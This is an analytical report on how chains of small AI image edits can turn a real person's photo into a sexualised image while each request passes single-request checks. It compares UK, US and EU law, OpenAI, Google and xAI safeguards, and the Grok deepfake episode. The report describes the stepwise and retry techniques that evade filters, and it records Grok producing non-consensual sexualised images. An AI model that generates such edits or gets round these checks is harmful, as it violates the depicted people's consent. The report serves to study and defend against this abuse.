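# Stepwise edits of a real person's photo that pass single-request safety checks, and how they might be detected

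## What is an incremental edit chain, and what does a check on single requests see?

AI image editors, such as those from Google, OpenAI and xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), change an uploaded photo according to a written instruction. An incremental edit chain is a series of requests in which each edit starts from the result of the one before. Chains are an ordinary way of working, and most editors encourage them. They become a safety problem when the photo shows a real person and each edit leaves that person a little more exposed.

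In one example, the source photo shows a clothed adult woman. The first edit changes her outfit to swimwear, and later edits make the clothing thinner and more revealing. No step is large, but the series can end in a sexualised image that the same system would have refused to make from the source photo in a single request.

Apps for making sexualised edits of real people's photos existed for years on the fringes of the internet, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The practice became mainstream in 2025, it reports, when Google, OpenAI and xAI updated their image tools in ways that let users change a clothed person's outfit to swimwear. The best-known episode involved xAI's chatbot Grok. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), users uploaded a picture, had Grok show the person in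 underwear, swimwear or transparent clothing, and could then post the result directly to the social network X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) examined a sample of 20,000 images that Grok generated around the turn of the year and found that about half showed people in minimal attire. By mid-January the share had fallen below 10% on X, although Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures.

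Providers have since blocked the most obvious approach. Michigan Public found that when reporters tried a direct swimwear request in July 2026, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused it and a free version of Grok returned an error. That test did not cover cases where a user reaches a similar image through several requests, none of which looks like the refused one.

### How a conversational editor works

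*Edit-R2 (2026)*, a paper on training models for multi-turn editing, numbers the images and instructions in an editing session. Image 1 is the picture the user starts with, and at each turn *i* the editor uses image *i* and instruction *i* to produce image *i*+1. Three turns therefore give four images. The editor produces image 4 directly from image 3, so image 4 depends on the source photo only through images 2 and 3.

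Stepwise editing is useful to ordinary customers because the editor leaves unchanged whatever the instruction does not mention, so the face, pose and room carry over from one version to the next. *SafeEditor (2025)* uses editing as a safeguard. Over several rounds of small modifications, its system turns a nude figure into a fully clothed one while the rest of the picture stays largely the same. The first round produces an image on the border between safe and unsafe. A chain that runs the other way passes through the same border region, and the person is still recognisable at the end.

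Developers' documentation treats chaining as a normal feature. xAI's *Image Editing* tells programmers to use each output as the input for the next edit, and Google's *Image generation with Gemini* describes refining an image through small adjustments over multiple turns. OpenAI's *Image generation* describes two interfaces. In the first, the developer sends an image and an instruction and gets an image back, and the request need not show that the uploaded image has already been edited. The second supports a conversation, with earlier images and instructions available as context. The provider holds that history, so a safety check could use it if designed to.

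A chain can also involve several users. A lawsuit covered by The Independent alleges that after Grok produced an altered image of the plaintiff, users had Grok alter that image further. Someone who joins a chain partway through may never have had the source photo.

### Where a check can sit

A per-request check judges one request without looking at earlier turns. Input checks examine the request text or the input image, while output checks examine the finished image before the user gets it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks at all of these points, plus one that considers the input image and prompt together. The table shows what reaches each check as a chain goes on.

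| Position of the check | Material at turn one | Material at turn three |
|---|---|---|
| Request text | First instruction | Third instruction |
| Input image | Source photo | Result of turn two |
| Finished image | Result of turn one | Result of turn three |

At the first turn, the input image is the source photo, so a check that compares input with output has the information needed to detect that a dressed person has been undressed. From the second turn onwards, the check lacks that information because the request no longer contains the source photo. The input is instead the image that the system generated and approved in the previous turn.

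By turn three, the text provides the least evidence, because late instructions tend to be short and depend on earlier ones. *Edit-R2* includes tasks in which the first instruction sets a rule for the whole session, such as making everything added later yellow. Someone who read only the third instruction would not know what colour to expect. The input image provides more information, but it shows an adult in swimwear and could be a holiday snapshot. Comparing it with the finished image reveals a modest change. The output check has the most information about the result of the chain, but it does not have the original photo.

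*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired 660 images, half safe and half unsafe, with nine fixed instructions each, and sent the 5,940 requests to four editing systems. When the instruction expressed a harmful aim, a Gemini model from Google refused 87.1% of requests and a GPT Image model from OpenAI refused 81.6%. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such as a request for better image quality, they refused 24.2% and 22.4%. These results suggest that both commercial systems responded mainly to the wording, which is mild at each step of an edit chain.

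Whether the input image was safe or unsafe mattered most for sexual content, where Gemini allowed 65.2% of requests on safe images and 24.4% of those on unsafe ones. This is encouraging, but less so for edit chains, because Yang and colleagues tested single requests and chose the unsafe images that an automated moderation tool scored highest, to exclude borderline ones. The images in the middle of an edit chain are borderline, so an input check that reacts to a plainly sexual upload may well not react at turn three.

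### Two kinds of chain

As an invented example, suppose a model gives every image of a person an exposure score, from 0 for fully covered to 1 for fully explicit, and the provider blocks any result above 0.80. The source photo scores 0.10, and three successive edits raise the score to 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75. The output check correctly passes all three results because each scores below the limit. No single edit adds more than 0.25, but the cumulative change, the difference between the newest result and the source photo, is 0.65.

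Now suppose a fourth edit raises the score to 0.85. The output check blocks the image without using the three earlier turns, because the image would be over the limit whatever its origin. This is a limit chain, which ends in an image that breaks an absolute limit, a rule about what an image may show regardless of what it was made from. *SafeVision (2025)*, an image-screening system, has rules of this kind. Its category for suggestive but not explicit images is a list of visible features, including thin swimwear and underwear, that a classifier can check in a single image. A limit chain therefore succeeds only if the output check makes a mistake or there is no output check.

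The chain that stops at 0.75, by contrast, ends with an image of an adult in revealing swimwear. A provider might reasonably allow that image if it showed an invented person or a model who had agreed to it. It is wrong here because someone made it from this woman's photo without her consent. We call this a consent chain. A more accurate output check would not help, because the check already reads the image correctly and the image doesn't show whether she consented.

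Pictures of this sort already circulate widely. 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* describes real photographs of actresses, often from red carpets, edited to make a dress more revealing or a pose more provocative. They contain no nudity, and the reporter, who covers deepfakes, doubted being able to spot them while scrolling. Some may have been made with a single edit, but they pose the same problem for checks, because the harm comes from the alteration, which isn't visible in the altered picture.

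Meta has both kinds of rule, and a recent dispute depended on which one applied. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, decided the case in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*. An Instagram user had posted a reportedly AI-generated clip of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with underwear visible in a few frames. Meta removes content that breaks its nudity policy whether or not the person consented, and it judged that this clip did not break it. Its policy on non-consensual intimate images requires a sign that consent was lacking, and Meta had found none it accepted, so it left the clip up for adults. Meta also told the Board that a report from the woman herself would have made the same clip a violation. The Board overturned Meta's decision and held that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default.

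*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem (2025)* points out that US federal law prohibits any sexually explicit depiction of a minor, regardless of consent, whereas consent matters for adults and the image data doesn't record it.

The source photo is therefore also necessary for recognising a consent chain, but not sufficient. The provider can use it to see that clothing has been removed since the upload, but not whether the user is the woman in the photo, someone she asked, or a stranger. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* likewise distinguishes sexual content from a likeness used without permission, and notes that catching the latter in advance requires knowing whose likeness it is and whether they consented. The institute proposes a strict default that generators should not depict a real person without that person's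 explicit agreement. Under that rule, the first swimwear edit would fail and the chain would never start. The refusals of July 2026 are a partial step towards this, but they cover one request rather than every route to the same picture.

Most existing tests provide little evidence about consent chains. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) include a multi-turn editing task and warn that filters that check a single step often miss harm that builds up through innocuous requests. But their chains start from an image the model generates from text, not from an uploaded photo, and the automated judges count a failure when the resulting image is itself harmful, so the task measures limit chains. A series that turned a real woman's portrait into an unremarkable beach picture would count as safe.

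### Why retrying is a different problem

Users can also get past a filter by repeating a request. Image generators give a different result each time, and checks make mistakes, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If a check misses a forbidden image with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 2%, fifty attempts give a chance of about 64%. Real mistakes are not independent, because a check that catches one image will usually catch a similar one, so the chance still rises with more attempts, but more slowly. Some tests account for repeated attempts. One test reported in EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* counted an attempt as successful if any of three images broke the rules.

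A user who retries keeps the same starting picture and goal and waits for the check to make an error. Drift, the gradual movement of the results away from the source photo, can happen without one. In the example above, the score would reach 0.75 even if the check were perfect, because each request differs from the last and starts from the previous result.

A provider can counter retrying by lowering the miss rate, limiting attempts, or treating a run of refusals as a warning. OpenAI already advises developers not to automatically resend a blocked image request unchanged. These measures don't address a consent chain, which may contain no refusals to count. One session can contain both, as when a user retries a step until it works and then builds on the result. A test that reports only whether a forbidden image eventually appeared does not distinguish between them. A fair comparison has to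 give the direct request as many attempts as the chain has turns.

### Three remedies

For a limit chain the natural remedy is a better output check. Three further proposals go beyond the single request.

A check can cover the whole conversation, judging the newest request together with the earlier instructions and images. For limit chains, this is a second safeguard that may stop the series before the forbidden image is made. For consent chains, it helps as long as the session still contains the source photo or a request that reveals where the edits are heading.

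The system can measure cumulative change by comparing each result with the source photo instead of the previous turn's result. This is the most direct remedy for consent chains, but it depends on the system having kept the right photo. If a user saves a result and uploads it in a new session, the new "original" is already altered.

The provider can link edits that show the same person's face, even across different conversations or accounts. A complaint described by Michigan Public suggests what checking requests one at a time can miss. It alleges that a man used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos from a single photograph of his stepdaughter, taken when she was about 11, and that the company sent one report about her to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation. Each image would have broken an absolute limit by itself, but only a record linking them would have shown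 that they all depicted the same girl. Keeping such a record requires recognising faces, including those of people who never used the service.

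## At which point does an edit of someone's clothing become prohibited?

The edits in the earlier example go from ordinary clothes to swimwear, then to thinner, more revealing clothing. Lawmakers in the UK, the US and the European Union have set limits at different points in this sequence, and companies such as X have set their own. The laws described here concern images of adults; sexual images of children fall under separate, stricter rules.

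### UK law counts underwear and wet clothing

The most detailed definition is in section 66D of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, which sets out when an image shows someone in an "intimate state". It covers sexual acts, use of the toilet and, most relevant to clothing edits, all or part of a person's exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. Parliament added the section through the Online Safety Act 2023, and it has applied in England and Wales since 31 January 2024.

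"Exposed" body parts include those that are bare, visible through "wet or otherwise transparent clothing", or covered only by underwear. A body part hidden by an object, an arm or a digital alteration, such as a blur on a nude image, also counts as exposed if the hidden area is about the size that underwear would cover, or smaller.

The text does not mention swimwear. A bikini often leaves part of the buttocks or breasts bare, which would meet the definition on its own, but another subsection exempts anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", apart from breastfeeding. An ordinary beach picture is therefore exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers an edit that puts the same bikini on a woman sitting at her office desk. The exemption depends on the kind of thing the image shows, and the wording does not specify how much the setting matters.

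Underwear and a bikini of the same cut show the same amount of skin, but the definition covers the underwear picture and most likely not the bikini picture. The two pictures would get nearly the same exposure score, so a filter meant to follow UK law has to recognise the garment as well as estimate how revealing the picture is.

The definition also covers a person "doing a thing which a reasonable person would consider to be sexual", whatever that person is wearing. An edit that changes the pose but not the clothing might therefore qualify, although a merely suggestive pose may not amount to doing something sexual.

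Section 66D first applied to the offences of sharing intimate images and threatening to share them. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* extended it to creating them. Since 6 February 2026, under a new section 66E, it has been an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult who does not consent, without reasonably believing that they consent. The image must look like a photograph or film. The creator need not show it to anyone, but has a defence if they prove a reasonable excuse.

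Section 66E has an exclusion that matters a good deal for edit chains. Modifying a photograph does not count as creating an intimate image if the result shows nothing intimate that the photograph did not already show and adds no other person. Someone who turns a clothed photo into a nude one therefore commits this offence, but someone who brightens an existing nude photo does not. The offence depends on a comparison with the photograph that was modified, as well as on a list of body parts.

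By the third turn of a chain, however, the user is modifying an image that the AI produced. If that image were the baseline, a user could argue that the latest edit added nothing intimate. This argument would appeal most to someone who joined the chain partway through, like the Grok users in the lawsuit who allegedly altered an already altered picture. The wording of section 66E seems to rule it out. The section distinguishes a photograph of the person from an image that only appears to be one, so the more natural reading is that the exclusion protects edits of real photographs. Schedule 13 to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) supports this reading, because it specifies that "photograph" includes an image altered by computer graphics for the sharing offences but does not extend that meaning to section 66E. The schedule leaves the definition of exposure unchanged.

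The 2025 Act also made it an offence to request such an image, even if nobody creates it. The relevant section describes requests directed to a person or made available to people, so a public post asking for an edit fits more easily than an instruction typed privately into an automated editor.

Section 66I, which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* introduced, extended the law to toolmakers. Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence to make or supply a program or service "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", with a maximum sentence of three years. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the supplier was providing it for that use, which is easier to show for an undressing app than for a general photo editor. A supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. Now that stepwise editing is a known problem, a court could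 well question whether checking each request alone meets that standard.

### US law starts at uncovered body parts

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) prohibits publishing a "digital forgery" or threatening to publish one, but not creating one. A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made with software, including by altering a real photo, and that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. If the person shown is an adult, a prosecutor must also show that they did not consent to publication, that they had not voluntarily exposed the same thing in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that publication caused harm or was intended to.

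The Act borrows its definition of "intimate" from a 2022 statute that lets victims sue, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. That definition lists the "uncovered" genitals, pubic area, anus or adult female nipple, along with sexually explicit conduct and the display of sexual fluids. It omits buttocks and contains nothing about underwear or wet or transparent clothing. Whether a nipple visible through sheer fabric is "uncovered" is arguable, but the word's ordinary meaning suggests that it isn't.

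The Act also required online platforms to set up a process by May 2026 for depicted people to request an image's removal. Platforms must act on a valid request within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". The images in an edit chain are similar but not identical, so a report about one does not oblige the platform to look for the others.

### EU law bans the tool and exempts edits that add no exposure

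The EU instead regulated the AI system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new prohibitions apply only from 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026), so on 5 December they had applied for three days.

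The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The article does not define intimate parts, but a recital, the explanatory text that guides interpretation, lists the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. Under the recital, partially nude pictures that do not reveal those parts are outside the ban, and clothing try-on apps are an example of a permitted use.

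A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended for such images, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recital suggests output controls, content classification and abuse detection, and says providers should account for foreseeable ways around them. This matters for chains of edits, because asking for a change in several steps requires no technical skill and is how the editors are meant to work. Organisations that use a system break the rule only if they use it to make such images. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so their conduct is left to criminal law. A separate 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing manipulated intimate images.

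Like section 66E, the European Union ban depends partly on how the edited image compares with the original. A system does not count as manipulating existing material if it neither increases the exposure of any depicted intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. This rule therefore allows changing the background of a nude photo, but not increasing the exposure, even if the picture was already intimate.

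The table compares each stage of a chain with the three definitions. "Inside" means the image meets the definition of intimate; the other conditions, such as lack of consent, must still be met.

| What the edited image shows | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | Usually outside, as ordinarily seen in public | Outside | Outside if intimate parts stay covered |
| Underwear | Inside, if it is all that covers the genitals, buttocks or breasts | Outside | Outside if intimate parts stay covered |
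| Wet clothing | Inside, if those parts are visible through it | Probably outside | Unclear if intimate parts are visible through it |
| Sheer clothing | Inside, if those parts are visible through it | Probably outside | Unclear if intimate parts are visible through it |
| Nudity | Inside | Inside, except for bare buttocks alone | Inside |

The three agree about nudity and mostly agree about swimwear. They differ over the middle of the scale, where a consent chain is likely to end because an output check will usually stop anything further along. For example, making a picture of a real woman in see-through clothing without her consent can be a crime in England. Publishing the same picture is probably not an offence under the US federal Act, although state laws may cover it.

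### Company rules can stop earlier

In January 2026, after the wave of Grok images, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying subscribers. The rule did not cover Grok's own website and app.

In the same announcement, X said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar attire in places where doing so is illegal. That condition is hard to apply because none of the three laws above names bikinis, and only the UK's covers underwear as such. A literal reading would make the block narrower than the announcement suggests, while applying it wherever a government had objected would make it broader than the law. The ban on edits is clearer because it has no such condition.

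OpenAI's and Google's policies describe categories of harm and do not list garments. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid non-consensual intimate content and the use of a person's photorealistic likeness without consent in ways that could confuse viewers about what is authentic. The likeness rule sets no threshold for how much of the body is exposed, so as written it could cover a realistic swimwear edit or a change of hairstyle. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars non-consensual intimate imagery and content made for sexual gratification. Neither policy specifies whether a swimwear edit is allowed. The refusals that reporters met in July 2026 suggest that both companies' chatbots then refused direct requests for swimwear edits, and may also have refused less revealing ones, which is stricter than any of the three statutes.

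### Skin or consent

All of these rules assume that an edit is worse the more skin it exposes, but a test that The Guardian published on 1 October 2026 shows that this assumption fails for the hijab. According to Arab News' *AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women’s images, Guardian finds*, ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab from an AI-generated image of a woman when the newspaper asked, but both refused to remove a dress from an AI-generated woman. Google's Gemini at first declined to remove the hijab, citing the subject's consent, but complied with a differently worded request. Anthropic's Claude, which has no image editor, replied that it would not make such a change anyway. When Arab News ran a similar test, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all complied.

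The chatbots' explanations matched their behaviour. Grok described removing a hijab as a fairly simple change to clothing or hair, while ChatGPT objected that removing the dress could expose the woman's body. A chatbot's account of its own refusal is weak evidence of the rule behind it, but the pattern is what one would expect from filters that mainly check for bare skin.

The woman in The Guardian's test did not exist, so nobody's consent was at stake, and the systems might have treated an uploaded photo differently. There is some evidence that other tools make no such distinction. In Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reports uploading photographs of women wearing hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services. Of these, 22 replaced the hijab with generated hair, and the other three gave inconsistent results.

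The Guardian began its investigation after Julien Odoul, a French far-right lawmaker, posted an image of a Muslim woman that had been altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. For a woman who covers her hair in public, an edit that uncovers it may be a more serious violation than a swimwear edit would be for someone else. None of the three statutory lists includes hair. Eviane Leidig, research director at the Center for the Study of Organized Hate in Washington, told the newspaper that such edits may not clearly break platform rules but are still harmful.

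The argument for drawing the line at consent is that the depicted person objects to a stranger deciding how much of her other people will see. The amount of skin shown is at best a rough guide to that, and it would also count against a revealing picture that a woman may want of herself. The three statutes partly reflect this argument, since consent can make an intimate image lawful under all of them. But consent matters only once the image shows enough skin or sexual activity to cross the legal threshold. Below that threshold, a person has no remedy under these laws, however strongly she objects to the edit.

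A filter can estimate exposure from an image, but not consent. Consent also applies to a particular act, so a file's status can change over time. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, consenting to an image's creation does not amount to consenting to its publication. The EU rule requires consent specific to the generation or manipulation in question, which in a chain would mean each edit that produces an intimate image. English law is looser and accepts general consent that covers the act. Whether a belief in consent was reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including any steps the creator took to find out. A court can hear evidence about that months later, but an image editor must allow or refuse the edit within seconds, usually based only on the request and the picture.

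I think the reply is right about images but too pessimistic about systems, because a provider can collect consent separately. Under the European Union recital, tools intended to make intimate images are expected to have a way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. General image editors have no such step, and adding one for every photo of a person would burden millions of ordinary edits.

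The source photo is easier to check than the woman's wishes. It shows what she was wearing at the time, which is usually some indication of how she was willing to appear. Software can detect that an edit removes clothing without knowing anything about her wishes. The photo is an imperfect substitute, because she may have uploaded it herself to try on a summer dress, or she may never have wanted it taken.

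### An absolute limit, a limit on change, or both

A filter can therefore apply a limit on change as well as an absolute limit, blocking any result that is too much more revealing than the source photo. The UK creation offence and the EU ban combine the two, since each lists body parts and then exempts edits that reveal nothing more. The US definition is an absolute limit. X's ban on edits is closer to a limit on change, because it concerns what an editor does to a picture of a real person.

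Once intimate parts are involved, any increase in exposure counts under the EU text, however small. A software filter, however, needs some tolerance, because a model's scores vary a little between similar images. If the filter allows an increase of *t* per turn over the previous result, *n* turns can add up to *n* × *t*. If it compares each result with the source photo instead, the total increase can never exceed *t*.

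The invented scores from the earlier example show which edits each limit catches. Suppose the absolute limit is 0.80 and the score may rise by at most 0.40 from the source photo.

| Edit | Source photo | Result | Absolute limit | Limit on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office clothes to revealing swimwear | 0.10 | 0.75 | Allows | Blocks |
| Swimwear to near-nudity | 0.70 | 0.85 | Blocks | Allows |
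| Beach photo with a new background | 0.60 | 0.60 | Allows | Allows |
| Headscarf removed | 0.05 | 0.10 | Allows | Allows |

A filter needs both limits to block the first two edits and allow the third. Neither limit blocks the fourth, because uncovered hair barely affects a score for how revealing or sexualised a picture is. To catch it, the comparison with the source photo has to identify which garments were removed, and the provider has to decide that removing a headscarf should be blocked.

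## What do providers say they check, and what have outside tests found?

OpenAI publishes more detail about its image checks than Google or xAI. Its two 2026 system cards, which describe a model's safeguards and test results, show how well the checks handle single requests, but neither describes comparing an edited image with the source photo. Journalists and researchers have documented what happens on services with weaker checks or none.

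### OpenAI tests its checks one prompt at a time

OpenAI's September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes checks by two models. A language model can refuse a request before anything reaches the image generator. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then examines both the generator's input and the finished picture.

The combined analysis of input image and prompt, meant to catch malicious edits, is newly listed. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, did not include it. It could help because Yang and colleagues found that commercial editors usually accepted an unsafe picture if the instruction was neutral.

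OpenAI doesn't say whether the analysis includes earlier turns. If it covers only the latest instruction and picture, it should work best on the first turn, when the input is still the source photo.

OpenAI tested the whole system by writing prompts intended to produce forbidden images and running them through Images 2.0 and two versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare. The table shows the share of prompts that produced an unsafe image the checks would have let through to the user. Because the prompts were adversarial, these rates don't indicate how often ordinary use produces such images.

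| Model | All categories | Sexual | "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 1.09% | 0.52% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 1.41% | 1.04% | 1.53% |
| Images 2.0 | 1.64% | 2.07% | 2.08% |

In the sexual category, Sunburst's rate of unsafe images is a quarter of that for Images 2.0, but none of the differences between the new models and Images 2.0 in this table is statistically significant. The card gives percentages rather than counts, and the smallest number of prompts consistent with all the percentages in the sexual category is 193. With that many prompts, there would have been one unsafe image for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 3%.

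OpenAI's "Other" column covers compromising depictions of real people and "image-based requests", along with unrelated material such as religious satire. The sexual category may therefore consist mainly of requests to generate an image from text alone. OpenAI gives no separate figure for sexualised edits of an uploaded photo.

With Sunburst, the checks blocked 89.1% of prompts in the sexual category, and only 10.4% ended in a harmless picture. Across all categories, the checks blocked 21.9% of prompts, and 77.0% ended in a harmless picture. A sexual request thus usually fails because a check detects something forbidden in it, but the separate steps of a consent chain may contain nothing forbidden.

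The April card shows how much each check contributes. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from adversarial prompts and had an automated grader judge each one ten times. The grader's consensus was that 685 of them broke OpenAI's policies. OpenAI then calculated recall, the share of those 685 that its checks caught.

The image check caught 87.3% and the prompt check caught 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1% and missed 27 images, about 0.9% of everything generated. The two checks overlapped heavily, but the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 images that the image check missed.

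Those 60 images allow a rough estimate of how much a chain might weaken the system. If every instruction is mild enough to pass the prompt check, only the image check remains, and the share of forbidden images that get through rises from 3.9% to 12.7%. The true share could differ, since images at the end of a chain may be easier or harder to recognise than the ones in OpenAI's test. The estimate also applies only to limit chains, because OpenAI measured recall on images that a grader had already judged to break policy. A realistic picture of a woman in revealing swimwear might not be among them.

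Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons about a request before producing an image. In that mode, 6.7% of 6,944 images broke policy, compared with 22.0% in standard mode, because OpenAI had trained the model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. The checks caught 87.5% of the forbidden images, a smaller share than in standard mode, and the prompt check alone caught less than half. The final rate of unsafe images was nearly the same in both modes. One plausible explanation is that the harmful requests the model failed to make safe were also harder for the filters to detect. If so, recall measured on blatant requests would overstate how well the same filters handle the later steps of a chain of edits.

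The two cards are not directly comparable. About 0.9% of Images 2.0 results were unsafe and undetected in April, but the September card gives 1.64% for the same product, so the prompts, the grading or the safeguards must have changed between the two tests. Both cards report results per prompt and neither covers a series of edits to one photo, so a low failure rate in either does not show whether the rate for a series of edits is high or low.

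OpenAI looks beyond single requests when it checks for biological risks. Reasoning models and human reviewers examine conversations after the fact, using some signals from the image-safety model, and OpenAI sometimes suspends accounts when it finds a continuing pattern of misuse. Both cards also mention broader offline monitoring and extra evaluations for risks to minors, but they describe a review of whole conversations only for biology. A similar review could look for sexualised edit chains, although it would find most of them after the user already had the pictures.

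### Google tests conversations for quality, and xAI publishes little

Google already tests its image editors over several turns. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), a model card from February, lists multi-turn editing among the capabilities that human raters judged by comparing results side by side. The June card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), adds that the tests covered both static and dynamic conversations, which presumably means that some followed a fixed script and others responded to what the model produced.

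These tests measure quality. The safety sections of the two cards are nearly identical and contain no results. They list automated and human evaluations during training, attempts by specialists to find weaknesses, assessments by staff outside the development team, and reviews before release. They refer readers to the cards for the underlying language models for more detail. Google's specialists may well have tried edit chains, but the image cards don't mention it.

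Google could probably add such a test without much difficulty. Its raters already follow an editing conversation and compare the results, so they or an automated grader could also record how much more exposed the person is than in the first picture. The test would need different conversations, because ordinary quality tests rarely involve removing someone's clothes.

xAI does not appear to have published a comparable card for its image model. It does publish Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with every request. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed against xAI in January on behalf of a woman in South Carolina, argues from these that xAI placed no restriction on sexual deepfakes of adults. According to the complaint, the instructions ruled out child sexual abuse material but otherwise left adult sexual content unrestricted.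 The complaint is one side's case, and a system prompt is only one possible safeguard. A separate filter could have blocked such images without appearing in it.

*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), published in June by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, gives a fuller account of xAI's checks. xAI described filters on inputs and outputs, including classifiers that look for particular words, and a comparison with lists of known child abuse images. Neither the word classifiers nor the lists are well suited to chains of edits, because a word filter depends on users choosing the expected words and lists of known images are of little use against a newly generated picture. X and xAI told the commissioner that in December users had got round their safeguards with innocuous-sounding terms.

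xAI and X had also underestimated the risk. In its privacy assessment of Grok, xAI rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as low risk, given the safeguards in place. It did not separately assess the Grok account on X, which replies publicly and was where most of the reported abuse took place. X's assessment did not cover the newer image model until March 2026.

By the time of the June report, xAI said it had become better at recognising requests to remove or alter clothing. It had also started developing and testing a check that considers the context of a user's prompts. This could cover the whole conversation or something narrower, depending on what xAI means by context. The commissioner accepted that the companies had added safeguards but concluded that they had not shown that these worked. xAI had given no figures for Grok's separate app and website, and told the regulator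 that it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made there.

### Most of the Grok images needed no chain

The commissioner's report also gives a timeline of the Grok episode. Users could edit images through the Grok account on X from about April 2025, and in July xAI introduced a model that preserved a person's face more faithfully. On 23 and 24 December, xAI rolled out an edit button on images on X, including those that other people had posted. A New York Times article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) traces the surge in interest to 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

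Grok's output then rose to nearly 600,000 images a day, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. The newspaper used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. According to Berger Montague, it estimated from these that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at about three million, or 65%, but also counted images of men and children.

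The AI Forensics figure of about half, from Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), covers the week before and is based on clothing alone. These percentages therefore measure different things and may differ without conflicting. They all indicate a very large number of revealing images.

Few of those images are likely to have required a chain of edits, since users have no reason to work in steps when they can get the result they want by asking for it directly. Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X* reports that Reuters counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis among the public requests to Grok during one ten-minute period. Users who wanted altered photos of women typically asked for the most revealing outfits possible.

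Other samples are consistent with this but don't prove it. AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok in its sample were replies to other people's posts, as would be expected if users made direct requests under strangers' photos. But a reply to an earlier Grok edit is also a reply to another account, so the figure could include some chains. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), examined 1,625 requests for abusive images and found that 72% concerned women. Because it selected requests that were already abusive, its percentages show who was targeted but not how common abuse was.

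All these studies sampled images or requests rather than following the series of edits made to a particular photo. The samples were enough to establish that the abuse was widespread and to identify who was targeted, but they don't show how many requests went into each image. Samples of published images also leave out the requests that Grok refused.

The effect of the new restrictions is similarly hard to measure. X and xAI began investigating on 28 December, blocked sexualised edits by the Grok account on 8 January and extended the block to their other Grok services on 14 January. X later told the Canadian commissioner that violations had fallen by about half, but did not disclose the number before or after. AI Forensics observed a much larger drop by mid-January, but measured it as a share of all the account's images, so a better filter and a change in what people asked for would both affect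 it.

The New York Times found that in the days after X tightened its rule, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made images of women in one-piece swimsuits. One would expect this gap if the filter targeted particular garments. Whether users then edited those images further is unknown. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found in mid-January that revealing deepfakes were still relatively easy to make with a free account, but it gave no success rate, so it does not show how often the restrictions failed.

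Months later, sexualised images and videos of famous women were still on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some may have dated from before the restrictions, so this is better evidence of how well xAI removed old material than of what its filters allowed at the time.

### Reuters told Grok that the people in the photos did not consent

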